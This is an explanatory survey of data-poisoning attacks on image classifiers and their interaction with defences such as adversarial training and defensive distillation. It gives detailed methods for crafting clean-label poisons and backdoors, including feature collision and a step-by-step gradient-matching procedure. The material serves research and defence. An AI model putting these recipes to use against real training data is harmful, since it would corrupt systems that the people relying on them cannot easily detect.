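# Data Poisoning of Distilled and Adversarially Robust Neural Networks

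## Training data, decision boundaries and two kinds of attack

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. It is one branch of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The field's best-known defences, including defensive distillation, adversarial training and randomized smoothing, address a different attack, in which someone alters the inputs to a trained model but not its training data. All three assume that the training data has not been tampered with. How well they work when it has been poisoned depends on the defence and the attack.

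A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph of a road sign, and returns one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop" or "speed limit". A learning algorithm fits this function to a training set, a collection of examples x, each paired with a label y that gives its correct class. The algorithm adjusts the function's parameters θ (for a neural network, its weights) until the outputs match the labels on most of the examples.

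The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's predicted class changes. If each example has only two measurements, one can draw the boundary on paper as a line between two clusters of dots, such as one for stop signs and one for speed-limit signs. Real inputs have many more dimensions. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and is therefore a point in 784-dimensional space, where a deep network's boundary is a folded surface that nobody can picture. As in the drawing, every input lies at some distance from the boundary, and the training examples determine where the boundary runs.

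### Moving the input or moving the boundary

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a stop sign as "speed limit" can alter either the input or the training data. An evasion attack alters the input at prediction time, for example with stickers or a few changed pixels, to push it across the decision boundary without moving the boundary itself. A poisoning attack alters examples before training to move the boundary, so that an unaltered stop sign falls on the wrong side.

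Training can be written as a function A that maps a dataset D to parameters θ = A(D), and f_θ(x) is the class that the trained model assigns to x. The evader keeps θ fixed and looks for a small change δ such that f_θ(x + δ) differs from f_θ(x). The poisoner keeps x fixed and looks for a dataset D′ such that the model with parameters θ′ = A(D′) misclassifies x.

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli write both attacks as optimisation problems, which shows why poisoning takes more computation than evasion. An evasion attack alters one input to raise a fixed model's confidence in a wrong class. Poisoning involves two nested problems. The outer one is to maximise the model's error on clean data, and the inner one is to train the model, so each change to a poisoned example requires, at least in principle, training the model again.

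### What a poisoner may want

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attackers' knowledge and access vary widely, but most poisoning research studies attacks with one of four goals.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to change the model's prediction on one or a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. For example, the poisoned model labels one particular photograph of a stop sign "speed limit" but classifies every other sign correctly.

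An availability attack aims to lower accuracy on test data in general. For example, a poisoned spam filter might discard so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, calls these attacks "indiscriminate" and illustrates them with a road-sign classifier whose straight boundary rotates as poisoned points accumulate on one side.

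A backdoor is a learned rule that produces the attacker's chosen output whenever a trigger appears in the input. For example, the attacker might put a small sticker on some training images of stop signs and label them "speed limit". The trained model then classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

A stability attack aims to make a model more vulnerable to evasion while keeping its ordinary accuracy high. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea with the example of a company that slightly perturbs every item in a dataset before releasing it for outside assessment. A competitor who trains on the dataset gets a model that performs well on clean inputs but fails when they are changed slightly.

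| Attack | Changes the training data | Changes the test input | Accuracy on clean test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | no | yes | unaffected |
| Targeted poisoning | yes | no | high, except on the chosen inputs |
| Availability attack | yes | no | falls |
| Backdoor | yes | yes, by adding the trigger | high |
| Stability attack | yes | yes, by a small perturbation | high |

In its taxonomy of attacks, the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control of both the training and the test data. Stability attacks seem to be a second case, although one person could poison the data and another could later perturb an input.

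An attack with any of these goals is harder to notice if it uses clean-label poison, meaning poisoned examples whose labels look correct to a human inspector, such as a picture of a dog with faint changes to its pixels and the label "dog". In label flipping, the attacker instead leaves the picture unchanged and labels it "cat". *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats the two as extremes of a single attack, with one limit on how much the features can change and another on how much the labels can change. The attack is clean-label when the label limit is zero and label flipping when the feature limit is zero.

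Clean-label poisoning matters for two reasons. First, as *SAGE* (2026) points out, it survives an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label. Second, the attacker sometimes doesn't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where anyone can submit a file to a shared analysis platform, but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label.

Backdoors are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attacked test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. If 1,000 stop signs carry the sticker and the model classifies 970 of them as "speed limit", the rate is 97%. NIST notes that an availability attack usually makes the standard performance metrics much worse, but a successful backdoor leaves them roughly unchanged, so accuracy on clean data cannot replace the attack success rate. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning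 Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore recommends reporting attack success rate explicitly, and adds that attack performance can vary substantially with the architecture, dataset and training protocol. A success rate measured in one set-up may not hold in another.

### Three defences built for prediction time

Knowledge distillation trains a student model to match the outputs of a teacher model, usually its probabilities for all the classes. Defensive distillation, which dates from 2015, uses the same procedure to make a network resist evasion. It uses a high softmax temperature, which spreads the probabilities more evenly across the classes.

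Adversarial training replaces each training input with a version perturbed to maximise the current model's loss. The size of the perturbation δ cannot exceed a fixed limit ε, so the learner minimises the worst loss that any allowed δ can cause, averaged over the training examples.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common prediction among them. The margin of that vote can be used to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the returned prediction.

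### What robustness at fixed parameters leaves out

All three defences aim at the same kind of guarantee. For given parameters θ and an input x,

f_θ(x + δ) = f_θ(x) for every sufficiently small δ.

A guarantee against poisoning has to cover something else. Let T(D) stand for all the datasets that the attacker could produce from D, for instance every dataset that differs from it in at most n examples. Then the guarantee reads

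f_θ′(x) = f_θ(x) for every D′ in T(D), where θ = A(D) and θ′ = A(D′).

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, state more generally that the property of interest must hold for the parameters that result from every permitted dataset. With 1,000 training examples and an attacker who can replace ten, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose which ten, even before counting the possible replacements. Sosnin and colleagues also observe that existing methods for certifying resistance to evasion do not carry over directly, because they examine a finished model, while a poisoning certificate has to account for the whole course of training. The formulas reflect this difference, since the training function A does not appear in the first guarantee.

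A classifier that takes a single number as input is enough to prove that the first guarantee does not imply the second. The training set has nine examples at −1 labelled "negative" and nine at +1 labelled "positive". A computes the average of each class, and the model assigns a new input to the class with the nearer average, so the boundary is at 0. The model classifies an input at 0.4 as positive, and no change to the input smaller than 0.4 can alter that.

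Now the attacker adds one example at 15 with the label "negative". The negative average moves from −1 to (−9 + 15)/10 = 0.6, and the boundary moves to 0.8. The model now classifies the unchanged input at 0.4 as negative. The input is again 0.4 away from the boundary, so the model is as robust at that point as it was before, but its answer is wrong. The model still classifies all eighteen original examples correctly, so a test on similar clean data would not reveal the attack. An outlier filter would easily catch the example at 15, but such a filter protects the training data, which robustness at prediction time does not do.

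Resistance to poisoning does not imply resistance to evasion either. A learning algorithm that ignores its training data and always returns the same parameters is immune to poisoning, but an attacker can still push inputs across the resulting model's decision boundary.

There is therefore no logical guarantee of protection, but the defences might still help in practice, because a backdoor trigger is often a small change to an input and adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small changes. Experimental results conflict. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that, on poisoned MNIST data with an "X" pattern as the trigger, adversarial training reduced the backdoor success rate from 1.00 under ordinary training to 0.05 or less. MNIST is a very easy image dataset, however, and *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises several other studies as finding that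 models hardened against certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a small change. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) tried several kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, and found that the kind used in adversarial training affected whether the backdoor survived.

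Adversarial training is less effective against stability attacks. Tao and colleagues proved, in a simple statistical model, that training-set perturbations of size ε can defeat adversarial training with the same budget ε.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Both attacks began in computer security. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes in wording could get a spam message past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Biggio and Roli stress the 2004 date because many later papers trace this research back only to 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to an image could fool a deep network.

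Poisoning attacks began in 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues generated fake suspicious network traffic to mislead Polygraph, a system that learned to recognise computer worms. In the same year, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which set out a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems and defences against them.

Two years later Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from the messages it receives. The attacker sends spam full of words found in ordinary mail. These messages are correctly labeled as spam in the training set, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. A focused version of the attack stopped victims from receiving particular emails. The focused version already fits the definition of targeted poisoning,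 although Cinà and colleagues date targeted poisoning to 2017.

These early attacks relied on tricks specific to each application. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used calculus instead, and its method needed no special knowledge of spam or worms. A support vector machine is a classifier that tries to leave as wide a gap as it can between its boundary and the nearest examples of each class. The attack calculates how the trained classifier changes when one training point moves slightly, then moves that point step by step in whichever direction raises the error most. In the runs the paper shows, with 100 training images of two different digits, adding a single point raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training sets were tiny, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

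Research then focused mostly on deep networks, at first on evasion attacks. Defensive distillation was an early defense, but two separate groups had broken it by 2017. Work from 2018 made adversarial training effective against many different evasion methods. Research on poisoning deep networks picked up in 2017, when Koh and Liang published a targeted attack and Gu and colleagues published BadNets, the first backdoor attack by poisoning. But by 2022, Cinà and colleagues found only a few works that studied evasion and poisoning together.

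Training sets have grown too large for anyone to check. LAION-400M lists the web addresses of roughly 400 million captioned images, so whoever controls an address decides which image a later download will fetch. Some of the domains had expired, and according to research that *SAGE* cites, an attacker could have bought enough of them to control 0.01% of such a dataset, or about 40,000 images in this case.

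## How crafted training points move a decision boundary

An attacker who controls 40,000 of 400 million training images must decide what to put in them. The best choice depends on how the victim's learning algorithm turns examples into a decision boundary. One can work out that choice by hand for the simplest learners, but nobody can compute it exactly for deep networks, so attackers use approximations that are feasible to compute.

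### Near the boundary or far from it

In another example, a nearest-mean classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. Class A has 100 examples with mean 0 and class B has 100 with mean 10, so the boundary is at 5. The attacker wants the model to assign an input at 5.5 to class A, and can add training examples but not change existing ones.

The boundary lies halfway between the two means, so the mean of class A has to rise above 1. If the attacker adds k examples labelled A at position p, the new mean is kp/(100 + k), which exceeds 1 when

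k > 100/(p − 1).

At p = 5, on the old boundary, the attacker needs 26 examples. At p = 20 they need only 6, and beyond p = 101 a single example is enough. No number of examples at p = 1 or below is enough.

A distant point moves a mean more, but it is also easier to spot. The six examples at 20 are labelled A but lie far beyond the centre of class B. If the victim discards every example labelled A that lies beyond 6, the attacker's best remaining position is 6 itself, where the attack needs 21 examples. The attacker can instead add twelve examples at 20 labelled B, which push the mean of class B from 10 to just above 11 and so also move the boundary past 5.5. That takes twice as many points as the mislabelled version, but their labels look right because 20 is on B's side of the boundary.

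A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Against this classifier, a single example at 5.51 labelled A flips the target, provided that no class B example is closer. The six examples at 20 have no effect on the target. The single example affects only a small interval around itself, whereas poisoning the nearest-mean classifier changes the class of every class B input between 5 and the new boundary.

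The two kinds of poison also call for different filters. A check on distance from the class average catches the group at 20 but may well pass a lone example at 5.51. A check that compares each label with those of the five closest examples catches the lone example but passes the group, because the five closest examples to each point at 20 are the other poison points, which have the same label. Placing poison near the boundary is therefore one of several strategies, and how well it works depends on the learner and the filter.

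### Two nested optimisations

To state the attacker's problem for any learner, write L(θ; D) for the training loss, the average penalty that a model with parameters θ incurs on a dataset D. Let P be the poisoned examples and V a set of clean examples that stands in for the data the victim will meet later. An availability attack is then

choose P to maximise L(θ*; V), where θ* minimises L(θ; D ∪ P).

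For targeted poisoning, the attacker replaces the first part with the loss on a single target x_t paired with the desired class y_adv, and minimises it. Researchers call this nested form a bilevel problem. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes it as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower then makes the best response. The attacker is the leader, and the victim is the follower, who responds by training.

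The obvious approach is to treat P like any other quantity in machine learning and follow the slope of the objective. But L(θ*; V) does not contain P. It depends on the poison only through the trained parameters, so the slope has two factors:

∂L(θ*; V)/∂P = ∂L(θ*; V)/∂θ* × ∂θ*/∂P.

The first factor is a gradient of the kind that training frameworks routinely compute. The second measures how the result of training changes when a poisoned example moves slightly. This is easy to calculate for the nearest-mean classifier, where moving one added example by one unit moves its class mean by 1/(100 + k) and the boundary by half that. A deep network has no such formula, because θ* results from many thousands of updates, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

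Influence functions get at the second factor through a property of the finished model. At a minimum of the training loss, its gradient with respect to θ is zero. If a poisoned example x moves slightly, the parameters have to move so that the gradient is zero again, and this condition gives

∂θ*/∂x = −H⁻¹ ∂(∇L)/∂x,

where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss with respect to θ and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. The 2012 attack on support vector machines used this idea, and so did Koh and Liang in 2017.

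In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) explained that for a model with p parameters, computing and inverting H takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². The small digit-recognition network in their experiments has more than 450,000 parameters, so H would have over 200 billion entries. Some methods avoid writing the matrix out. Even then, the formula holds only where training has reached a minimum, and people usually stop training a deep network well before it has done so with the necessary precision.

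Influence analysis is still used despite these problems, partly because a rough estimate is often good enough. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for poisoned data, uses it to work out what poison must do to succeed. To a first approximation, each poisoned example contributes separately to the attacker's objective, so a small set of them must push the model in the same direction to outweigh a much larger clean dataset.

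Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed back-gradient optimisation, which does not require training to be complete. The attacker trains a model for a fixed number of steps, between 60 and 200 in most of the experiments, then goes back from the last step to the first, adding up how each update would have changed if the poisoned example had been slightly different. The total gives the direction in which to move the example. The attacker moves it, retrains the model and repeats the process. Storing every intermediate set of parameters would take too much memory, so the algorithm reconstructs them as it works backwards by undoing each gradient step.

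This worked well on small models. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, poison making up 15% of the training data raised the error rates of two linear classifiers to as much as 30% and of a small neural network to 25%. On MNIST digits, an attack designed to get 8s misclassified as 3s used less than 4% poison and raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

The attack mostly failed against the 450,000-parameter network. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoned images to 1,000 training images of three digits, the network's error rose only slightly. Ten poisoned images computed for a linear classifier on the same task raised its error from 2% to 4.3%. The researchers suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to poisoning, but noted that this was a single proof-of-concept experiment.

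Lu and colleagues found that back-gradient is equivalent to a known algorithm for Stackelberg games, and replaced it with one that uses second derivatives more fully. They also trained a separate network to generate tens of thousands of poison points at once, whereas most earlier methods made them one by one. They report that their attack is much more effective than its predecessors and at least ten times faster. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the same bilevel poisoning problem to test approximations of the second-derivative matrix that take less computation. Many attackers don't try to solve the bilevel problem at all. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) attributes the appeal of heuristic methods to the problem's computational difficulty.

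### Feature collision

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the most influential heuristic, which exploits a common shortcut called transfer learning. The victim downloads a trained network and retrains only the last layer on their own data. The other layers stay fixed and turn each image x into a list of numbers f(x), its features. The last layer draws a flat boundary in that feature space.

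The attacker picks a target image t, say a particular fish, and a base image b from the class they want the fish to end up in, say a dog. They then look for a poisoned image

p = argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term is small when the network's features for x match those of the fish, and the second is small when the pixels of x match those of the dog. The coefficient β sets the balance between them. Both terms can be small at once because the features are such a complicated function of the pixels that tiny changes to an image can change its features a lot, a weakness that evasion attacks also exploit.

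The computation starts from the dog picture and alternates between two steps. One adjusts the pixels to bring the picture's features closer to those of the fish. The other moves the pixels part of the way back towards the original dog. After up to 1,000 rounds, the attacker has a picture that any human would label "dog" but whose features are close to those of the fish. The victim adds it to the training set with that correct label. To fit it, the last layer has to tilt its decision boundary so that the picture falls on the dog side, which puts the fish on the dog side too because its features are nearly the same.

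Shafahi and colleagues tested this on the image network InceptionV3, with 900 dog images and 900 fish images as training data. They targeted each of 1,099 test images in turn, adding one poisoned image to the training data each time, and every attack succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, and the decision boundary in feature space rotated by an average of 23 degrees. Koh and Liang's influence-function attack succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

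The perfect score is partly due to the set-up, as the paper acknowledges. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any example, including the poison. A model with far more data per weight would not necessarily fit the poison as easily.

A single poisoned image failed, however, when the victim retrained every layer. In these experiments, a small network was trained on CIFAR-10 from pretrained weights, and the poison was a frog image aimed at an airplane. The boundary in the last layer barely moved. Instead, the earlier layers changed until they no longer confused the poisoned frog with the airplane, as the attack required, and the frog's features moved back among those of other frogs.

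To get around this, the attackers blended the target into each base image at 30% opacity before computing the poison. They also used about 50 poisoned images, each made from a different base. This made it harder for the network to learn features that separated the target from all of them, and success rose to about 60% when the target was a bird and the poisons were dogs. Making all the poisons from a single base image did not work. The paper compares that case to adversarial training, because the network is trained on many perturbed versions of one picture with its correct label and becomes robust to them.

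Even in these successful attacks, the last layer's boundary rotated by at most a fraction of a degree, while the target's features moved across it. In pixel space, though, the set of images classified as "dog" still expanded to include one particular bird, as it does in transfer learning. So "moving the boundary" can mean rotating the last layer's boundary or changing the features that feed into it, and a defender who monitors only the last layer will miss the second kind of change.

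Later versions use several poisons. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surrounds the target with poisons in feature space instead of trying to place them at the same point. If a flat boundary leaves all the poisons on one side, everything between them, including the target, is on that side too. A refinement called bullseye polytope places the target near the centre of the poisons. *Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu) adapts feature collision for an attacker who does not know the victim's model.

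### Gradient matching

Feature collision assumes that the features stay roughly fixed. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) targets networks that the victim trains from random initial weights, which have no learned features at the start.

The easiest attack would be to insert the target image itself into the training data with the wrong label. Each training step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the mislabelled target would push the model towards predicting the attacker's class for that image. A human checking the labels would spot that example, but the attacker may be able to alter other, correctly labelled images so that their gradients push the parameters the same way.

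Let g_adv be the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. Let g_poison be the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images x_i + Δ_i with their correct labels. The attacker chooses the perturbations Δ_i to minimise

B = 1 − ⟨g_adv, g_poison⟩ / (‖g_adv‖ ‖g_poison‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposed. The formula ignores the gradients' lengths because they vary so much during training that no fixed set of images could match them throughout.

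In one training step with step size α and full training gradient g, the victim's loss on the mislabelled target changes by approximately −α⟨g_adv, g⟩, where g_adv is the gradient of that loss. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, a step that fits the training data also moves the target closer to the attacker's class.

The procedure needs one trained model and no simulation of the victim's training:

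1. Train a network on clean data, or download one, and keep its parameters fixed.
2. Select a small share of the training images that already belong to the class y_adv, and give each a random perturbation within the allowed limit.
3. Crop, shift or flip the images at random, as the victim is likely to do during training, and compute B.
4. Adjust the perturbations to lower B, and cut back any pixel change that exceeds the limit.
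5. Repeat for 250 steps, start over from new random perturbations eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest B.

The random crops and flips in the third step were essential. When the victim used such transformations and the attacker had not allowed for them, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 dropped from 100% to 32.5%. Including them in the attack raised the rate to about 91%.

Geiping and colleagues also proved that if the gradients remain aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, the victim's training will drive the parameters to a stationary point of the attacker's loss. The first condition is strong, because the attacker aligns the gradients at a single set of parameters while the victim passes through thousands of others, and no theorem guarantees that the alignment carries over. In their measurements, it did carry over, with the average alignment staying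 positive throughout training on poisoned data but turning negative after the first phase on clean data.

To compare the objectives fairly, the earlier ones were put into the same procedure, and the victim models were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. The limits on pixel changes are out of 255 brightness levels.

| Objective | Six-layer network, pixel limit 32 | ResNet-18 (18 layers), pixel limit 16 |
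|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.8% | 3.8% |
| Feature collision | 52.5% | 1.3% |

The two feature-based objectives still work on the shallow network but fail on the deeper one. This is consistent with the explanation that deep networks trained from scratch change their features in a way that separates the poison from the target.

The saving in computation was just as important. An earlier attack had succeeded against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 by simulating a few of the victim's training steps on 24 models. By Geiping and colleagues' count, this took nearly 8,900 passes through the training data. They estimated that it would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Gradient matching took less than four hours. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned and a pixel limit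 of 8, it changed the target's classification in 80% of ResNet-18 models trained from scratch.

These results weaken the suggestion that depth protects a network, but they do not refute what Muñoz-González and colleagues observed. They were trying to lower overall accuracy, which is much harder than changing one prediction because it requires changing thousands.

Both methods are now established benchmarks. *SAGE*, a filter published in October 2026, still uses feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching as its three tests for poisoning without a trigger, with 500 poisoned images for CIFAR-10. Other researchers have since designed poisons for victims who use adversarial training.

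### Why some targets are easier than others

The 90% in the table is an average over ten targets, each tested on eight victim models, and such an average can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They trained eight victims for each of the 900 combinations. The average success rate was 79%, but the attack succeeded every time for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17%.

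The nearest-mean example gives one reason to expect this, because a target only slightly deeper inside its class can require many times as much poison. If the target is at 7 instead of 5.5, the mean of class A has to rise above 4 instead of 1. That takes 26 examples at 20, up from 6, or 401 at 5, up from 26. Shafahi and colleagues had already found something similar in 2018, when their attack succeeded on 70% of the airplanes that the clean network was least sure about, compared with 53% of airplanes chosen at random.

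The distance to the boundary is harder to measure in a deep network, so Xu and colleagues looked for substitutes that a defender could compute without running an attack. The first, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct predictions that clean models make on an input over the whole course of training. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 networks from different random starts for 40 epochs each (an epoch is one pass through the training data), which gives 4,000 predictions per image. If 3,900 of them are correct, the EPA is 0.975. An image whose predicted class keeps changing during clean training presumably lies near a boundary, so a small shift in that boundary would be enough to misclassify it.

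Among airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 images with the lowest EPA and 47% of the time on the 50 with the highest. The model's confidence at the end of training did not reveal this difference. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes that the finished model classified with over 99% average confidence. Attempts to make the model classify them as birds succeeded 47% of the time in the group with higher EPA and 91% of the time in the other.

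The poison may have contributed little to some of the successes on low-EPA images. One car in the paper has an EPA of 0.0275, which means that clean models almost never recognised it as a car. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and class, the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted, and Xu and colleagues removed these before their more detailed analysis. EPA also predicts attack success much less well for ordinary images than for extreme ones. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with success was only −0.14 for gradient matching, though it was −0.51 for bullseye polytope.

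EPA requires the correct label. When a defender doesn't have it, they can use the dominant prediction score, which is the share of predictions that go to whichever class comes up most often. Neither measure takes account of the class that the attacker wants, which also matters: an airplane may be easy to turn into a bird and hard to turn into a frog. For this Xu and colleagues propose the poisoning distance,

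δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with parameters θ − ηg assigns x_t to y_adv,

where θ are the clean parameters and g is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label. It is the length of the single training step that would be enough to flip the target if the attacker could dictate that step. A fourth measure, τ, takes the parameters reached by this step and calculates a lower bound on the share of poison needed before training could settle there.

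The two finer measures usually rank the attacker's options correctly, but not always. For ships, the average δ was 0.085 for the easiest class to reach and 0.119 for the hardest, as expected. For horses the order was reversed, with 0.137 for the easiest and 0.106 for the hardest. δ also varies widely within each group compared with the differences between groups, so it is more useful for deciding which inputs to check first than for predicting the result of a single attack.

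How much the choice of target matters depends on the amount of poison. With 1% of the training set poisoned, gradient matching succeeded on nearly all dog images, regardless of EPA. At 0.1%, it succeeded on 66% of the low-EPA dogs and 26% of the high-EPA ones. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, EPA failed to identify the more vulnerable targets. In one test, the attack succeeded on 66% of the high-EPA targets and 25% of the low-EPA ones, the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since predictions that are noisy throughout training give little information about where an image lies. EPA is therefore unreliable for defenders with small or difficult datasets.

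### The hardness of counting label flips

All of these measures are estimates. An exact measure might be possible for linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum w·x + b of an input's features and choose the class by its sign. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only flip training labels. It defines the robustness of a training set, for a given target, as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every resulting label and also gives the target the attacker's class.

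They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. A proposed set of flips is quick to check, but a fast algorithm that was correct for every dataset would also provide fast solutions to a large family of other problems that have no known fast general method.

The proof starts from one of those problems, vertex cover. Given a set of points, some joined by lines, the task is to choose as few points as possible so that every line has a chosen point on at least one end. Gupta and colleagues turn such a diagram into a training set with one feature per point, plus one extra. Each point becomes a negative example with a 1 in its own feature. Each line becomes a positive example with a 1 in the features of both its ends and in the extra feature. The target has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants it classified as negative.

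Suppose first that b is zero. A negative target means the extra feature has a negative weight. A line's example can then be positive only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight. A positive weight makes that point's own example positive, so the attacker must flip its label. The flipped points must therefore include at least one end of every line. Flipping a line's label instead never reduces the total, since flipping one of its ends also takes one flip. So the smallest number of flips is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

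The published sketch has a gap because it allows b to take any value. If every weight is 0.9 and b is −1, the classifier fits all the original labels and makes the target negative with no flips. The theorem is still true, and a simpler construction proves it by giving the target a feature that is zero in every training example. The weight on that feature can put the target in either class without changing any training prediction, so the robustness equals the smallest number of training labels that a linear classifier has to get wrong. Computer scientists have long known that this number is NP-hard to compute.

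NP-completeness hinders the defender more than the attacker, because an attacker needs only one set of flips that is small enough, while a defender who wants a guarantee has to show that no smaller set exists. Gupta and colleagues' tool, RobustRange, computes upper and lower bounds on the smallest number of flips needed. For the upper bound, it adds many copies of the target with the attacker's label, trains a classifier and counts how many original labels that classifier gets wrong. For the lower bound, it splits the training set into small parts, solves each one exactly and adds up the results.

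In a dataset of handwritten digits, the tool found a 0 that a linear classifier could classify as a 4 after two label changes among about 1,400 training examples. The victim would not necessarily have learned that classifier, because the definition requires only that one exists. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels the tool had found for each target in this dataset and trained normally, the resulting model predicted the attacker's class only 17% of the time. On a set of film reviews, it did so 99% of the time, but there the tool had flipped about a quarter of the labels.

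The lower bounds are often too weak to be reassuring. For a census dataset with about 80,000 training examples, the average upper bound was 2,542 flips and the average lower bound was 87. The lower bound was zero for at least half of the test points.

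## Defensive distillation when the training set is poisoned

The attacks described so far target a network that trains directly on the labels in its dataset. Defensive distillation trains two networks in succession. The first trains on the original labels, and the second, which the defender deploys, trains only on labels produced by the first. Because the first network learns from the poisoned data, distillation generally gives the second little protection against poisoned labels.

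### Two trainings at a high temperature

Defensive distillation was introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which first circulated in 2015. Knowledge distillation usually compresses a large teacher into a smaller student, but defensive distillation uses the same architecture for both networks because its aim is to resist evasion attacks.

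A classifier's last step turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. For N classes with logits z_1 to z_N, the softmax function at temperature T gives class i the probability

F_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_l exp(z_l/T).

Ordinary networks use T = 1. As T rises, every probability approaches 1/N, and as T falls towards zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. Defensive distillation has four steps:

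1. Train the teacher on the images and their original labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities, known as soft labels.
3. Train the student on the same images with the soft labels in place of the original ones, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and deploy the student.

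Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to help. One was that soft labels carry more information. A teacher might give a badly written 7 a probability of 0.6 of being a 7 and 0.4 of being a 1, whereas the original label pushes the network towards complete certainty. The other concerned gradients. Many evasion attacks work out which pixels to change from the slope of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which is

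∂F_i/∂x_j = (F_i/T) Σ_l F_l (∂z_i/∂x_j − ∂z_l/∂x_j).

If the logits stay fixed, raising T makes this slope smaller. The temperature returns to 1 at deployment, but they expected the weights to retain the lower sensitivity. They called this an intuition that still needed formal analysis.

In the first experiments, the researchers took 100 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to turn each image into each of the nine other classes by changing at most 112 input values. With distillation at T = 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points at every temperature they tried. The average slope of the network's output with respect to its input was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. The researchers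 left attacks at training time to future work.

### Why the protection against evasion failed

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) showed that the distilled network's tiny gradients were a numerical side effect.

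The slope formula gives smaller gradients for fixed logits, but the logits change during training. The network lowers its loss by bringing the probability of the labelled class close to 1. Since the softmax divides the logits by T, this requires logits roughly T times larger than at T = 1. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

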